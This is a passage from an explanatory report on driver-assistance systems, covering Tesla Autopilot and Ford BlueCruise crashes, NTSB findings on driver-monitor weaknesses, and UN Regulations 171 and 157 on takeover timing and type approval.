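In more than half of the crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to respond, about twice the average takeover time in the meta-analysis. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA identified the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less than one second before the impact or not at all, and 78 percent steered that late or not at all. The drivers apparently did not notice the hazard until it was too late, so slow reflexes cannot explain most of these crashes.

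The figures do not measure how often drivers using Autopilot are inattentive, because the sample leaves out those who braked in time. In addition, most of the hazards were obstacles in the road rather than lane errors, though a driver who does not notice a stopped truck is unlikely to notice a faded lane line.

Attentive drivers could have avoided most of these collisions or made them less severe, as a defender of Level 2 would expect. But the drivers who crashed had passed Tesla's checks on whether they were engaged, which supports Koopman's claim that telling people to supervise is not enough. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had combined weak driver monitoring with a system that drivers could use in many conditions. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot, acknowledging that its controls might be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision.

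### Steering switched off by accident

In another group of crashes in the NHTSA analysis, the car left its lane without any error by the steering software. If a driver turned the wheel firmly enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered it. The agency's detailed review found 55 such crashes, in which the driver seemed to have switched off Autosteer without intending to or realising it. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

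A monitor that checked the lane-detection network would not have helped, because the network may have been working correctly. Becker and colleagues would class the event as an improper transition, in which the driver is unsure who is steering. A simple rule could detect the danger when cruise control is on, lane centering is off, and the driver's hands apply no torque to the steering wheel as the car approaches a line. To be useful, the rule would have to trigger an alert within a second or two.

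The design of the override also matters. In the competing systems that NHTSA tested, lane centering paused while the driver steered and then resumed by itself, whereas Autosteer resisted the driver's input and then switched off completely. A pause makes an accidental nudge less dangerous, but a driver who wants to take over must be certain that the system will not start steering again at the wrong moment.

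According to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ Tesla driver did makeup on Autopilot before crashing into trucks*, a woman who crashed on Route 206 in New Jersey had been using Autopilot for about 20 minutes when she moved up in her seat to fix her eye makeup. Investigators think that she grabbed the steering wheel as she moved, that this switched off Autopilot, and that the car then veered into oncoming traffic. She told police that she had expected the car to notice if she fell asleep.

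The cause of another New Jersey crash has not yet been established. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla Model Y ran off the left side of Route 55 in Vineland, crossed the grass median and hit an oncoming SUV, killing its driver. Police said that the Tesla's driver had lost control. Lambert (2026) found in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* that Tesla had marked the driver assistance as "Verified Engaged" in its report to NHTSA. This label means only that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, as UA.News explains in *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash*.

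That period is about five times as long as the whole sequence in Mountain View. Autopilot or FSD could have steered the car off the road, or the driver could have switched the system off by accident or taken over and then lost control. Tesla withheld its description of the crash and the software version as confidential, so the public record does not show which of these happened.

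## Ford BlueCruise: whether drivers notice and understand the return of control

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, combines lane centering with adaptive cruise control and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. The public record of two fatal BlueCruise crashes is much fuller than that of the Vineland crash, and shows which mode was active and how each car classified its driver's attention. Both cars hit stationary vehicles while lane centering was holding them in their lane, so the steering had not malfunctioned. The crashes are evidence about the driver as a backup when the car does not react to a danger. Years earlier, Ford had also tested whether drivers notice and understand that a car is handing back the steering.

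### From hands-free to hands-on to no steering

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) describes the system in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the model involved in both crashes.

| State | Where it works | What the driver must do | What the car checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-free | Mapped motorways that Ford calls Blue Zones, up to 80 mph (129 km/h) | Watch the road | Gaze and head position, by camera |
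| Hands-required | Most roads with clear lane lines, up to 113 mph (182 km/h) | Watch the road and hold the wheel | Gaze and head position, and torque on the wheel |
| Standby or off | Any road | Steer | No BlueCruise checks |

To switch on either mode, the driver has to look ahead and hold the wheel while the car is in the middle of a lane with visible lines on both sides. If the driver accelerates past 80 mph in hands-free mode, the car automatically changes to hands-required mode and shows a different icon in the instrument panel. The car keeps steering, so a driver who misses the new icon may feel no difference. If the car detects no torque on the wheel for 15 seconds, in which it travels 500 m at 120 km/h, it shows a visual alert, followed by stronger alerts.

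BlueCruise provides steering support only while the lane lines are visible and the car stays in its lane. The NTSB lists a warning to resume control but gives no timing for it. Drivers can make small steering corrections within the lane without switching BlueCruise off, so an accidental nudge of the wheel is less likely to leave nobody steering than it was with Tesla's Autosteer.

According to NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), the cruise control also does not respond to stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph (100 km/h) or more. The NTSB puts the threshold at 65 mph. Ford chose a limit because sensors can mistake distant signs and bridges for stopped vehicles, and braking for no reason is dangerous on a motorway. The owner's manual does not mention this limit, so drivers who have seen the car stop behind others at lower speeds may expect the same on a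 motorway.

### Ford's studies of 2018 and 2019

The Wall Street Journal's *hands free driving systems confuse drivers but carmakers push for more* describes internal documents that Ford gave to NHTSA and that the newspaper read unredacted. In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, on a highway near Grand Rapids, Michigan. Super Cruise's first signal to resume steering is a flashing green light, which 80 percent of participants did not notice, although they noticed later warnings. A quarter wrongly believed that Super Cruise would bring the car back if the steering failed and the car left its lane.

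With 40 participants, the 95 percent confidence intervals would be about 65 to 90 percent for the share who missed the light and 14 to 40 percent for the share who held the false belief. Even the lower bounds are high for a safety function. But missing the light does little harm if the later warnings leave the driver enough time to respond.

The false belief that the car will steer back is harder to remedy, because a clearer alert might not correct it. Drivers who hold this belief may notice the car crossing the line and still do nothing, and a gaze camera would class them as attentive. With BlueCruise, they would be waiting for the car to steer back after steering support had ended.

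In 2019, Ford tested its system, which was still in development, on Highway 101 in California. The Wall Street Journal's report on the test gives no sample size. More than half of the drivers did not press the correct cruise control button, and 60 percent believed the car would return to its lane by itself. When Ford simulated an event that required them to take over, 10 percent did not respond to the initial warnings. That is the highest share that ISO 26262's rough guide allows for a C2 controllability rating, and ten times the share it allows for C1. Some of these drivers would presumably have responded to later warnings.

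Ford says it then refined the dashboard graphics and alert wording before launching BlueCruise in 2021. It adds that nearly all participants in pre-launch tests understood the critical components after a single drive, and that it has since found no signs of confusion in customer feedback or its own research. General Motors says the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or its customers' familiarity with it.

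Drivers probably learn quickly, but a driver who understands the system after one drive may still miss a warning months later. The Wall Street Journal doesn't mention a repeat of the takeover test with the finished design. A repeat would have been the best evidence that the new graphics and wording helped.

It can be hard to establish after a crash who was in control, as two crashes of F-150 pickups show. In one of them, in May 2025, the pickup sped up on an exit ramp near Toledo, Ohio, hit a guardrail and rolled over. The driver's wife, a Ford engineer who was in the passenger seat, said that he had tried to switch BlueCruise off and that it had not responded. Ford says its data show that he had switched the cruise control off and pressed the accelerator all the way down, and that neither BlueCruise nor the cruise control was active in the last 20 seconds. If so, he may have thought the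 pickup was speeding up by itself when he was pressing the accelerator.

The other crash, in Georgia in September 2021, is closer to a lane-keeping malfunction. The driver died, and his family says the truck planned a path off the road as he tried to take an exit, leaving him no time to notice. Ford says the truck had only the hands-on version of the system, which performed as designed. The family's lawsuit was still pending when the article appeared.

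### San Antonio: three looks at the road in five seconds

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 120 km/h on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, for reasons the NTSB could not determine. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for about 400 m, or 12 seconds. The Ford hit it without braking or steering away, and the Honda's driver died.

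Earlier in the trip, the Ford had twice changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and shown a visual alert to hold the wheel. Both times, the car detected the driver's hands within two seconds. This driver therefore noticed the return of control when the car showed an alert.

Before the crash, the car alerted the driver only about his gaze. It gave a visual alert with a chime 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. In the last five seconds, he looked at the center screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and back at the road after each glance, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He had been following navigation directions to a charging station.

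The module that should have stored the radar and camera detections recorded nothing about the crash, so it is unknown whether the sensors picked up the Honda. Automatic emergency braking was on but did not activate. The cruise control would not have slowed the car at that speed even if it had detected the Honda. Braking at 8 m/s² from 120 km/h takes 70 m, so a driver watching the road would have had nearly ten seconds to start braking. He could also have changed lanes, as a driver ahead of him had just done.

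### Philadelphia: eyes forward, no response

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024, another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the speed limit was 72 km/h. It hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped behind a Toyota Prius, apparently to help after a breakdown. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra's driver, who was getting out. Shortly before, another car had swerved around the stopped cars.

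This time the module did record the last two seconds.

| Time before impact | What radar and camera detected together | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 s | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right, probably the Genesis | None |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | No vehicle | None |
| 0.4 to 0.2 s | A stationary vehicle, first 15 m and then 8 m ahead | None |
| Under 0.2 s | The stationary vehicle | Software requests a collision warning |

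Emergency braking required a confidence level of 5 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the level for the stationary vehicle was 0. The camera by itself never detected a threat. The NTSB could not determine whether the warning reached the driver, but it would have come too late in any case.

The car had given the driver a gaze alert 26 seconds before impact and recorded her eyes as back on the road three seconds later. For the last five seconds, it recorded her as looking through the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a driver-facing camera image from two seconds before impact shows her forearms on the steering wheel and an object resembling a phone in her left hand, at the top of the wheel. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Police charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. She has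 pleaded not guilty, and WTOP reported in March 2026 that the court had not set a trial date.

The curve and a slight crest limited the view of the Elantra to about 160 m. With the same braking as before, an attentive driver would have had 2.9 seconds to respond at 117 km/h and 6.7 seconds at the speed limit. The Genesis may have hidden the Elantra for part of that time.

### Why the monitor rated both drivers as attentive

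BlueCruise monitors the driver through a camera on top of the steering column. Software estimates where the driver is looking and assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the center screen or the instrument panel. Only the windshield counts as attentive. If the driver looks elsewhere for five seconds, the car gives a visual alert with a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, the chime comes three seconds after the visual alert. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration. Finally, it brakes to 10 km/h, or to a stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

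In San Antonio, the gaze estimates appear to have been correct, and the failure was in the simple timer that used them. Any look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. Under this rule, a driver could repeatedly look at a screen for 4.8 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds, spending 96 percent of the time looking away without an alert.

A driver who looks at the road for only 0.2 seconds can't be relied on to recognise a hazard. The NTSB cites an experiment in which younger people needed about 0.25 seconds and older people about 0.45 seconds to recognise a hazard in 80 percent of road scenes. Half of the scenes in that experiment contained a hazard. In another experiment, only 1 percent did, and people who saw the scenes briefly missed 57 percent of the hazards. Driving on a motorway at night is much closer to the second experiment, because hazards are rare.

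Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, has a stricter test for its top ratings: the car must warn a driver who has looked away for a total of 10 seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. In San Antonio, the driver's two periods of looking away before the alerts added up to at least ten seconds. A monitor with this rule would therefore have detected a pattern of distraction by the second alert, unless he had looked at the road for two seconds between the two periods. None of his three looks in the last five seconds would have reset the count.

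The monitor in the Philadelphia car had a different weakness, as it could mistake a look at a phone for a look at the windshield. The NTSB put a test driver in a parked Mach-E, matched his position to the picture from the crash and had him look at a phone held at the top of the steering wheel. The system classified his gaze as directed at the windshield, whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at a marker on top of the wheel without a phone, the system correctly classified his gaze as directed at the instrument panel. The camera could not see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield, so the software could use only the direction of his gaze. The test driver was 8 cm taller than the driver in the crash, so the match was not exact. The monitor was also not designed to detect drowsiness or intoxication.

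The Wall Street Journal reports that Ford told NHTSA both drivers had ignored warnings for about 30 seconds, but the NTSB's data do not support this. In San Antonio, both alerts were the first audible step in the warning sequence, so the driver must have looked up between them. In Philadelphia, the car recorded the driver's eyes as on the road within three seconds of the alert. The alerts worked by the monitor's measure, but the drivers' attention did not return to the road for long enough to avoid the crashes.

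### The NTSB's findings and Ford's reply

The NTSB found that the probable cause of each crash was the driver's failure to respond, due to distraction and overreliance on the automation, and in Philadelphia also to alcohol. It lists the San Antonio car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. For Philadelphia, the contributing factors it lists are the driver's speed and that BlueCruise permitted it. The car has a speed assistant that reads speed limits, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow 20 mph above the limit. They can also switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise is steering, although neither driver had done so.

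The NTSB recommends that Ford change several things in its new vehicles:

- The driver monitor should add up short distractions, distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone, and time its alerts to keep eyes-off-road periods short.
- Emergency braking should always be on when BlueCruise is in use.
- The speed assistant should use tolerances that suit the road, the traffic and the system's abilities.

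It also asks NHTSA to require all new cars with Level 2 systems to have similar driver monitoring and to record alerts and system faults. The recommendations to Ford do not cover cars already on the road.

In *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, Skores quotes Ford's reply that the investigation found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the timer's acceptance of a 0.2-second look was a design insufficiency rather than a fault.

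Ford also told The Wall Street Journal that drivers who pay attention are safer with its system than without it, and that customers have driven more than half a billion miles with it. The safety claim is plausible because an attentive driver and a working system can each catch some of the other's errors, but the mileage does not prove it without a crash rate for similar drivers on similar roads. The NTSB cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, which did not find lower crash rates for Nissan and BMW models with Level 2 systems. Those cars were from 2013 to 2019 and not all their drivers were attentive, so the study does not refute Ford's claim.

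Ford's claim also depends on drivers paying attention, which they may do less when the system is on. Several studies cited by the NTSB found that drivers do other things more often while a Level 2 system is steering. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, told the Associated Press that people who take their hands off the wheel will probably take their minds off driving too, according to a report carried by WTOP. The Philadelphia crash is weak evidence for this, because a driver with that much alcohol in her blood would have been dangerous in any car.

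Crash counts can't settle the question, because Ford does not learn of every crash. It learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post in an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. From July 2021 to December 2025, Ford reported 35 incidents with Level 2 systems to NHTSA and Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla learned of most of its incidents from data sent by the cars, so the difference is weak evidence of which system is safer.

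### NHTSA's investigation and independent ratings

NHTSA opened its own investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. It covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024. NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash, but some of these involve Ford and Lincoln models that have only hands-on lane centering. Ford told The Wall Street Journal that nine crashes involved hands-free BlueCruise.

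In the reports that involved no crash, NHTSA found a pattern of the cruise control failing to slow for a stopped or slow vehicle, so that the driver or the emergency braking had to brake hard. Some of these drivers evidently acted as a backup without any request to take over. The agency plans to evaluate how well drivers respond when a situation exceeds the system's limits. The two fatal crashes raise this question but are not enough to answer it for drivers in general. NHTSA asked Ford for more data in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). After the NTSB presented its findings on 31 March 2026, Shepardson reported that NHTSA had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

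The magazine Consumer Reports, which began rating Level 2 systems in 2023, and the IIHS, which began in 2024, both rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other makers' systems, according to the NTSB. The IIHS tests include a driver holding an object shaped like a phone. A system can compare well with others and still have serious gaps, especially when the two organisations disagree about some of the same cars. Neither tests how the cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle, so a buyer could not learn from their ratings that, at motorway speeds, BlueCruise leaves this task to the driver and the emergency braking.

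## What the law requires when the system can no longer steer

In the United States, Ford could decide for itself how long a BlueCruise driver may look away before an alert. In Europe and many other markets, a national authority must approve a design before cars with it go on sale (type approval), and UN regulations set some of these alert times. The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises (Level 2). Its *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, which drives on motorways by itself until it asks the driver to take over (Level 3).

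Regulation 171 entered into force on 22 September 2024. Its 01 series revision, with rules for hands-free driving and for manoeuvres the car starts by itself, has been binding since 26 September 2025, according to a notice from the United Nations (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) records that a 02 series went to a vote in June 2026. Countries have six months to object after the UN notifies them of an amendment, so the 02 series is very unlikely to take effect before the end of 2026. For Regulation 157, the 01 series of January 2023 applies, which raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

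### Failures and system boundaries under Regulation 171

Regulation 171 words its requirements at three levels of strength. If a system "shall" do something, it must do it in every test. If it "shall aim to" do something, it may sometimes fail, provided the manufacturer can explain why and show that the car is still free of unreasonable risk. If it "shall be designed to" do something, an authority checks this mainly by examining the design.

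An active system must be able to detect failures, including non-electrical ones such as a blocked or misaligned sensor. It only has to "aim to" detect its system boundaries, which are the limits of the conditions it was designed for, such as a lack of usable lane lines. Most faults therefore fall under the strict wording and many insufficiencies under the looser one. The looser wording is realistic because no known rule detects every misread lane.

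The manufacturer must list the boundaries its system can detect and explain how the system detects them. For any declared boundary the system cannot detect, the manufacturer must convince the authority that the car is safe anyway. An error nobody anticipated, like the one on white pavement in Florida, may fall into neither category.

| What the system detects | What it must do | Minimum warning |
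|---|---|---|
| A failure | End the affected support safely, and gradually if that is safe | Visual |
| A boundary ahead | Inform the driver with "appropriate lead time" | Manufacturer's choice, subject to review |
| A boundary exceeded | Notify the driver immediately and end support in a controllable way | Manufacturer's choice, subject to review |
| At a boundary, a front tire starting to cross a line while the driver is not steering | Keep assisting as far as possible | Visual, plus sound or vibration |

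None of these duties specifies a time in seconds. When the system fails, the law also allows a silent light to be the only sign that steering support is ending, although drivers respond faster to sound. An authority could still insist on sound, because another clause requires everything the system does, including after a failure, to remain controllable for the driver.

Under that clause, manufacturers must allow for the driver's reaction time. The 01 series, in the version published by the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), adds a minimum for hands-free driving. Manufacturers must assume that the driver needs at least one second to respond to an alert and take hold of the wheel, unless they can show by other means that the car remains controllable. One second is less than half the 2.14-second average for Level 2 in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, so a design that allows only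 one second would give most drivers too little time.

Regulation 171 generally caps lateral acceleration at 3 m/s² for cars and average lateral jerk over half a second at 5 m/s³, the same values from which comma.ai derived openpilot's limits. The 01 series allows up to 3.3 m/s² for no more than two seconds. The law sets no numerical limit on how long the system may take to detect a malfunction.

### When the driver does not respond

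The most detailed time limits in Regulation 171 concern the driver's attention. The system must monitor the driver's hands and eyes, and may use head position when it cannot determine the gaze. The table shows the deadlines at speeds above 10 km/h in the original version, which covers hands-on driving. It adds up the separate steps, counting from the moment the driver looks away or lets go.

| Step | Driver looks away | Driver lets go of the wheel |
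|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 s | 5 s, or 10 s if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 s | 15 s, or 20 s |
| Alert to take over the steering at once | 13 s | No separate deadline |
| The car starts to bring itself to a stop | 18 s | 25 s, or 30 s |

A manufacturer may warn earlier or skip steps. To stop, the car uses the risk mitigation function defined in UN Regulation 79, the general regulation on steering. If the system can also suggest or initiate lane changes, it must be able to move to a slower lane or an emergency lane on a motorway when that is possible and safe. After more than one such stop, the manufacturer must prevent the driver from switching the system on again until the car is next started. After the Xiaomi crash, Zhu Xichan proposed a much stricter rule that would withdraw the system after two or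 more ignored warnings.

Regulation 171 requires a look back at the road to last at least 200 milliseconds to count as renewed attention. The duration must also suit the situation, and manufacturers must address repeated short glances away from the road. BlueCruise's 200-millisecond threshold would meet the minimum, but its simple timer would probably fail the requirement on repeated glances.

UNECE also forbids an automatic change to any other system that continuously steers or controls speed when the driver switches the assistance off. This rule is relevant to the crashes in which Tesla drivers switched off Autosteer by accident while the cruise control kept the car moving. If a firm turn of the wheel counts as switching the assistance off, the rule would forbid Tesla's practice of leaving the cruise control on. If it counts only as an override, the system may stay active as long as the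 driver's input has priority.

### Regulation 157: ten seconds and a stop

A Level 3 system has to manage all situations, including its own failures, without relying on a driver watching the road. When it reaches a situation it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, the legal term for a takeover request. UNECE requires a transition demand for both planned events, such as reaching the motorway exit where the trip leaves the permitted road, and unplanned ones, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. When the demand begins, the car also has to turn off any built-in display the driver is using for something other than driving, such as watching a film.

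The system keeps driving during the transition phase. The warning has to become stronger and include vibration no later than four seconds after the demand to take over starts. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand starts. It slows down in its lane, normally at no more than 4 m/s², with its hazard lights on. If the lane markings are not visible, it has to follow a suitable path based on the surrounding traffic and the road. The 01 series also allows it to change lanes to reach a better place to stop.

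After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately instead of waiting ten seconds. The narrow definition of a severe failure covers rare failures of essential parts, such as an electronic control unit, and failures of the vehicle itself, such as a loss of power or brakes. A single failed sensor counts only if something else also affects safe operation. The regulation allows for the system no longer meeting all its requirements after a severe failure, but the system must still aim to return control safely.

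Ten seconds is longer than most measured takeover times, but a driver who has been watching a film may touch the wheel long before understanding the traffic.

### Lane markings that end in a bend

Suppose a car travels at 108 km/h through a flat bend of 500 m radius, 0.9 m from the outer line, and reaches a resurfaced stretch with no lane markings yet. If the steering stops at once and the wheels straighten, the car reaches the edge of its lane after about 1.0 second, as calculated for openpilot. The table shows three cases. In the first and third, the system detects the missing markings immediately. In the second, it does not detect them and steers straight ahead, and the driver looks away just as the markings end.

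| Time | Regulation 171, loss detected | Regulation 171, loss not detected | Regulation 157, loss detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Driver gets a notice; steering support begins to end | No alert | Transition demand; the car keeps steering |
| 1.0 s | The car reaches the edge if support ended at once | The car reaches the edge | The car is still in its lane |
| 4 s | No further deadline | No alert | Latest time for the stronger demand |
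| 5 s | No further deadline | Latest time for the request to look at the road | The car keeps steering |
| 10 s | No further deadline | Stronger request under way | Earliest start of the minimum risk manoeuvre |
| 17.5 s | No further deadline | Alert to take over under way | The car stops, if it began braking at 10 s and brakes at 4 m/s² |
| 18 s | No further deadline | Latest start of the stop | The car is stationary |

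The Level 3 car covers 300 m in the first ten seconds and another 112 m while braking. A warning alone, however early, would not be enough, because the car must be able to follow the road for more than 400 m without lane markings, for instance by using a detailed map or detecting the edge of the pavement.

In the undetected Level 2 case, the car leaves its lane four seconds before the first deadline for an alert. The times in Regulation 171 are counted from when the driver becomes inattentive, so they limit how long a driver can be inattentive before anything goes wrong. They offer little protection once the car is heading the wrong way. The clause on crossing a line does not help either, because the line is missing. Regulation 157 has no timetable for an undetected loss, but it makes the system responsible for managing the situation.

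When a Level 2 system detects the loss, the requirement depends on what counts as ending support "in a controllable way". If support fades steadily over two seconds, the car drifts 15 cm in the first second, and a driver who responds by then can easily correct it. But the car reaches the edge after 1.8 seconds, before a driver who takes the overall average of 2.7 seconds can respond. For that driver to respond just as the car reaches the edge, the fade would have to last about 6.6 seconds, and the car would still be moving outward at 1 m/s. To give the same margin to a driver who takes 5.8 seconds, the time that covers 99 percent of drivers in the earlier example of takeover times, the fade would have to last over a minute. A Level 2 car with such a long fade would need to steer without markings nearly as well as a Level 3 car.

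The manufacturer may also avoid the problem by declaring that its system does not depend on lane markings. Regulation 171 addresses whether the system continues to steer when its only guide is a single line, a road edge, a curb or a row of parked cars. A system that steers without markings has to use other information to find a suitable path. Missing markings are then no longer a boundary that triggers a notice, and the car relies on its perception to follow the unmarked stretch correctly.

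### An independent monitor or a safety demonstration

Neither regulation requires a monitor that is independent of the learned driving function. Regulation 157 requires a continuous self-check for failures and sensor range, and defines it as "an integrated function". Regulation 171 requires the system to detect failures but lets the manufacturer choose the method. Its annex on safety assessment mentions a separate backup system only as one of several possible designs. The annex requires independent audits of the manufacturer's internal processes, but not of the checks in the car.

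The manufacturer has to provide a safety demonstration that lists, for each kind of failure, the values the car monitors and the warning the driver gets. The manufacturer must also analyze situations in which a system without faults misinterprets its surroundings, so the annex covers a misread lane. The authority checks whether the explanation is understandable and logical and whether the manufacturer has completed suitable tests. It then runs its own tests, including some at system boundaries.

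The authority tests the response to faults by simulating a failure in at least one unit, but it must not test simultaneous failures of separate units. It can therefore simulate a dead camera, but not a joint failure of the camera network and its monitor if the two run on separate units. The manufacturer's own analysis may examine such a combination, and a single physical cause, such as low sun, could still affect both in a road test. But no clause requires proof that the network and its monitor are independent. A manufacturer could argue that a confidence score from the network itself is enough, and the authority would have to judge whether it is.

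Emergency braking, which must remain available while the assistance is active, is the closest thing to a required second layer. The car also needs either a lane departure warning or a function that prevents lane departures. Regulation 171 does not require these functions to use a different camera or software from the lane keeping, so a car can comply even if lane keeping and the departure function depend on the same painted line. The regulation also lets the system suppress emergency steering functions where other regulations permit that.

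### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD (Supervised) in April 2026. It used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval regulation, an exemption for new technologies that do not comply with existing rules (UNN, *Tesla still without FSD Autopilot in the EU*). RDW then asked the European Commission to extend the approval to the whole EU.

Tesla probably needed the exemption because the 01 series allows system-initiated manoeuvres only on motorways, and only while the car still requires hands on the wheel. Ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026) describes Tesla's system as hands-off and eyes-on, and the system also makes turns on city streets. The proposed 02 series would permit system-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways and during hands-free driving, but the exemption let Tesla sell its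 system before the regulation allowed them.

At a UN meeting in January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring in the 02 series but warned that the additions might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. The car would do more of what a Level 3 system does, but the driver would not get the ten seconds to take over that Regulation 157 guarantees.

Other countries can recognize the Dutch approval nationally, and six had done so by late September. Together with the Netherlands, they had about 12 percent of the EU's population. By late November, about a dozen countries had recognized it, including Italy. An EU-wide approval needs the support of 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the population. Even if Germany and Italy joined the first seven, they would together represent only about 44 percent, so the outcome depends on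 several other large countries.

Tesla had said that the responsible EU committee might vote on its supervised self-driving system on 6 October 2026, but no vote took place. CNA's *EU vote on Tesla's supervised self-driving system pushed back* had reported before the meeting that the agenda set aside 25 minutes for the subject and listed only further discussion. The next meeting was postponed from 1 December to 15 December. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that its draft agenda mentions a possible vote for the first time. As of early December, the EU has therefore neither approved nor rejected the system. A rejection would invalidate the national approvals, according to ecomento, which cites Reuters.

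Much of the public dispute has concerned speed rather than takeovers. Sweden and several other countries worry that the system exceeds speed limits, while countries that approved it reply that the driver is responsible for obeying them. Regulation 171 partly supports Sweden's position. It requires the system to stay within the maximum speed derived from the driver's setting or the detected limit, and bans a default setting that always adds a margin to the limit. A driver may still choose a higher speed on a particular road, but the system must then signal that the car is above the limit.

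The name was another concern, because Regulation 171 forbids manufacturers to mislead customers about a system's level of automation. Tesla had already offered to rename the system when Germany's transport minister backed fast EU-wide approval in early October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Tesla now sells it in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving. The same committee had approved Ford's BlueCruise in March 2024, with Germany as its sponsor, a month after the San Antonio crash and before Regulation 171 was in force.

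The case also shows a risk of relying on a safety demonstration. When a regulation leaves "controllable" to the authority's judgment, drivers' protection depends largely on the depth of the review, and outsiders can't check that judgment as they could check a ten-second deadline. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports, based on emails, that Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Companies often argue about the scope and price of an inspection, and the pressure does not prove that RDW tested too little.

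### China and the United States

China is preparing a mandatory national standard for what it calls combined driver assistance. Its industry ministry published a draft for comment in September 2025 and planned to apply it to new models from 2027. Like Regulation 171, the draft requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, give stronger warnings if the driver does not respond, and finally act to reduce the risk. The final text may differ. In January 2026, China's representative told the UN working party that it was still developing the standard and following Regulation 171 closely.

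The two sets of rules may not fully match. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* records that China objected in May 2026 to a proposed category of "highway-like" roads, which does not fit China's road classification. A carmaker might then have to set different limits on where the same software may steer.

The United States has no federal performance standard for lane centering or for returning control to the driver. Manufacturers certify their own cars against existing safety standards, and NHTSA can investigate a defect and seek a recall after the cars are on the road. A US manufacturer can therefore choose a longer gaze timer than Regulation 171 allows, or none. It can also introduce a better monitor without waiting for approval, but the evidence that a monitor is bad may be crashes.

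After approval, Europe also requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which the assistance was on at some point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds. The shorter period excludes more crashes that had nothing to do with the system, but it could also exclude a crash in which the system released the steering six seconds before impact and the driver never took over. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025) describes a supplement that adds guidance on how authorities can share these reports through a common database.

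### Fixed times or proven outcomes

A fixed time limit is easy to test. An engineer can cover the driver's eyes in a test car and check with a stopwatch whether the alert comes within five seconds. The result does not depend on which country's authority runs the test or how hard the manufacturer negotiates. Drivers also benefit because they can expect similar warnings from different makes.

No fixed time suits every failure, since even the attentive drivers in the Leeds experiment took much longer to respond to gentle failures than to sharp ones. Manufacturers can also treat a legal minimum as the design target, as may happen with the 200-millisecond glance.

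An outcome-based rule would instead require that drivers actually keep the car in its lane. The manufacturer could achieve this with an earlier warning, a slower fade, a stored path or better driver monitoring, whichever works best in its car. Regulation 171 moves in this direction. UNECE contrasts the regulation's general methods with the older Regulation 79, which sets specific requirements for each use. Regulation 171 combines an audit, physical tests and monitoring in service, which together are meant to cover situations that no one has tested. A regulation with a separate rule for each manoeuvre would also need an amendment whenever a manufacturer invented a new manoeuvre.

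Regulation 171 defines controllability as a measure of the probability that people can avoid harm, but sets no minimum probability. Suppose it required 99 percent of drivers to stay in the lane after a given failure. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a manufacturer would need to test 299 randomly chosen drivers once each, without a single departure. If the requirement were 90 percent, 29 drivers would be enough. The 299-driver test would be expensive but feasible for a company that sells hundreds of thousands of cars. Repeating it for every kind of failure and every software update would not be feasible, and this is the best practical argument for keeping some fixed times.

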